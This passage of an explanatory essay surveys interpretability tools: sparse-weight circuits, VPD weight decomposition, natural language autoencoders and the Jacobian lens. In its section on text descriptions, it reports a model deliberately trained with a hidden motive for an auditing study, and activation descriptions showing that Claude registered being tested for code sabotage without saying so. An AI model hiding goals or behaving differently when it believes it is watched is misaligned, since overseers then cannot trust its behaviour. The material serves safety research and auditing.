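The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it selects the matching mark. The four main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. They may therefore be used for other tasks too, and some did respond to more than one thing in ordinary code.

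A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. The average shrinks as a list gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Correctly predicting an unexpected mistake is better evidence for an explanation than a neat diagram, and this prediction also held for ordinary models of similar ability, which had not been made sparse.

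*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, extends this to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the surviving weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

This approach has much greater drawbacks than the other three. Gao and colleagues call their models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match leading models. Greater sparsity makes a model of a given size less capable. Increasing model size improves both capability and readability, but the team found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day.

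To get around this, they trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with small networks called bridges that translate between the two at every layer. They trained the combined system to keep working when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through. The sparse model then serves as a readable stand-in for the ordinary one, though the results so far are preliminary.

The 16-fold difference may also exaggerate the benefit of sparse training. It is based on counts of connections between single neurons and channels, which are poor units for analyzing ordinary models because one neuron often takes part in many unrelated computations. Dividing the ordinary model into better units might make its circuits smaller too.

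### Taking an ordinary model's weights apart

Bushnaq and colleagues are looking for such a way. Their method, VPD, leaves the model as it is and writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ + Δ, so that Wx = Σ uᵢ(vᵢ·x) + Δx.

Each piece reads the incoming vector x along one direction v and writes to the output along one direction u. If x has no component along v, the piece adds nothing to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and Δ contains whatever part of the matrix they leave out.

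Countless sums of this kind would give the same matrix. VPD searches for one in which few pieces matter for any given input and any combination of the others can be removed without harm. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score of a wrong answer and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly irrelevant pieces together would not detect that these two matter, but removing only the second would break the model. VPD therefore trains against an adversary that looks for the most damaging combination. The search for circuits in sparse models freezes everything outside the circuit at once, so it could overlook a pair like this.

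Bushnaq and colleagues took apart a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They compared the pieces with transcoders, relatives of the SAE that are trained to approximate a layer's computation. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' features, reproduced the model's output more accurately for the same number of active parts, and were less likely to split one concept into several.

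In the attention layers, the pieces usually spanned several heads. One pair of them detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". A researcher examining one head at a time would have seen only fragments of this.

Since the pieces add up to the model's real weights, changing one changes the model. Bushnaq and colleagues used this to rewrite by hand part of how the model predicts emotions. An SAE's directions have no such direct link to the weights, because they describe the activations those weights produce.

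This is good evidence that an ordinarily trained network contains readable parts, but the network is only about a sixtieth the size of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Steerling-8B, where the structure was built in, is more than a hundred times larger than that network. VPD doesn't obviously reduce accuracy, since it leaves the model unchanged, whereas weight sparsity reduces it a lot. Nobody appears to have compared the two directly by training a sparse model, applying VPD to an ordinary model of equal ability, and measuring the circuits for the same tasks.

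### Turning activations into text

Other tools describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses three copies of a language model. The first stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second learns to turn an activation into a text description, and the third learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so nobody has to know in advance what the activation means.

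Natural language autoencoders can produce descriptions as long as the subject requires, without being limited to single vocabulary entries, as the logit lens is, or to a fixed list of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions from one Claude model contained the word "rabbit" before the model had written the line of verse that was to end with it.

In a harder test, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive that caused dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors who had the text descriptions, but not the training data, identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when they used other interpretability tools.

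The descriptions have also included things missing from models' written output. In a test of whether Claude does damage while writing code, the descriptions mentioned being tested in 16% of cases, although Claude's own text never did. The figure was below 1% for real conversations, so the tool does not produce this remark everywhere.

But the descriptions can be wrong. One included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the original text. The training method makes such errors likely because, if an activation represents clothing in general, an invented jacket may help to rebuild it as well as a true statement would. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. Claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked against the original text the way quotations can. Even a correct description, like a successful probe, does not show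 that the model uses the information.

The tool is also impractical to run on every token of a long text or throughout a model's training, because it writes hundreds of tokens for each activation. Tools that need less compute are improving as well. Where the logit lens skips layers, the Jacobian lens replaces them with a single matrix that estimates how a small change in a middle layer affects later ones, averaged over many examples. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding groups of examples that give noisy estimates. In their preliminary tests, the new version was better at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

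Anthropic has used the text descriptions to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, considers it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations, though these methods are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain whole networks and towards work that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its steps, so a monitor that reads only the text has less information.

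This is also the strongest practical argument for the second position. The models that most need monitoring already exist, and their developers are unlikely to retrain them with sparse weights.

### Which limits can a better tool remove?

Better tools help, without any change to the model, when the information is present in an unexpected form or place. Visual tokens in some models looked almost empty through the logit lens, but Krojer and colleagues found information in them by comparing them with words in context. Quadratic probes found object binding that linear probes had mostly missed.

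No tool can restore what the system has discarded, such as a street sign lost in resizing. A text description might still name the street, but the name would be a guess from the rest of the scene. A fluent guess is more misleading than a probe that scores at chance. The only fix is a component that keeps the detail, such as a higher-resolution encoder.

Powerful tools can also report answers that the model has not worked out yet. At the equals sign in 347 + 231, a model that writes one digit at a time may have computed only the first digit of 578. A strong enough tool could read both numbers from the activations, add them itself and report the full answer. Hewitt and Liang's worry that a probe may learn the task itself applies even more to a tool that is a language model. Reading at a later token avoids the problem. Making all three digits appear at the equals sign requires a tokenizer that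 encodes the answer as one token.

Spelling is different because anyone with the tokenizer's vocabulary can look up how a token is spelled, so researchers don't need a tool to recover it. The model itself may lack the ability to use the letters, and Rabe and colleagues found that putting them into the embedding only partly provides it. Training on tasks that require spelling would probably do more, just as further training taught Qwen3.5 to count coloured blocks that its encoder already represented.

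Editing depends more on the early components than reading does. A tool can trace a feature that peaks on the wrong patch back to the object that caused it, but editing that object alone is difficult if its information is spread over the whole picture. Training can encourage an encoder to keep information local, as DINOv3's objective seems to, or fit a connector to a particular tool, as VISTA's added loss does. With a finished model, a researcher can look for an edit that changes many vectors at once. Such an edit can change one object without affecting another as long as the later layers treat the two differently somewhere. If those layers use the same number for both objects, no edit to that number can change only one of them.
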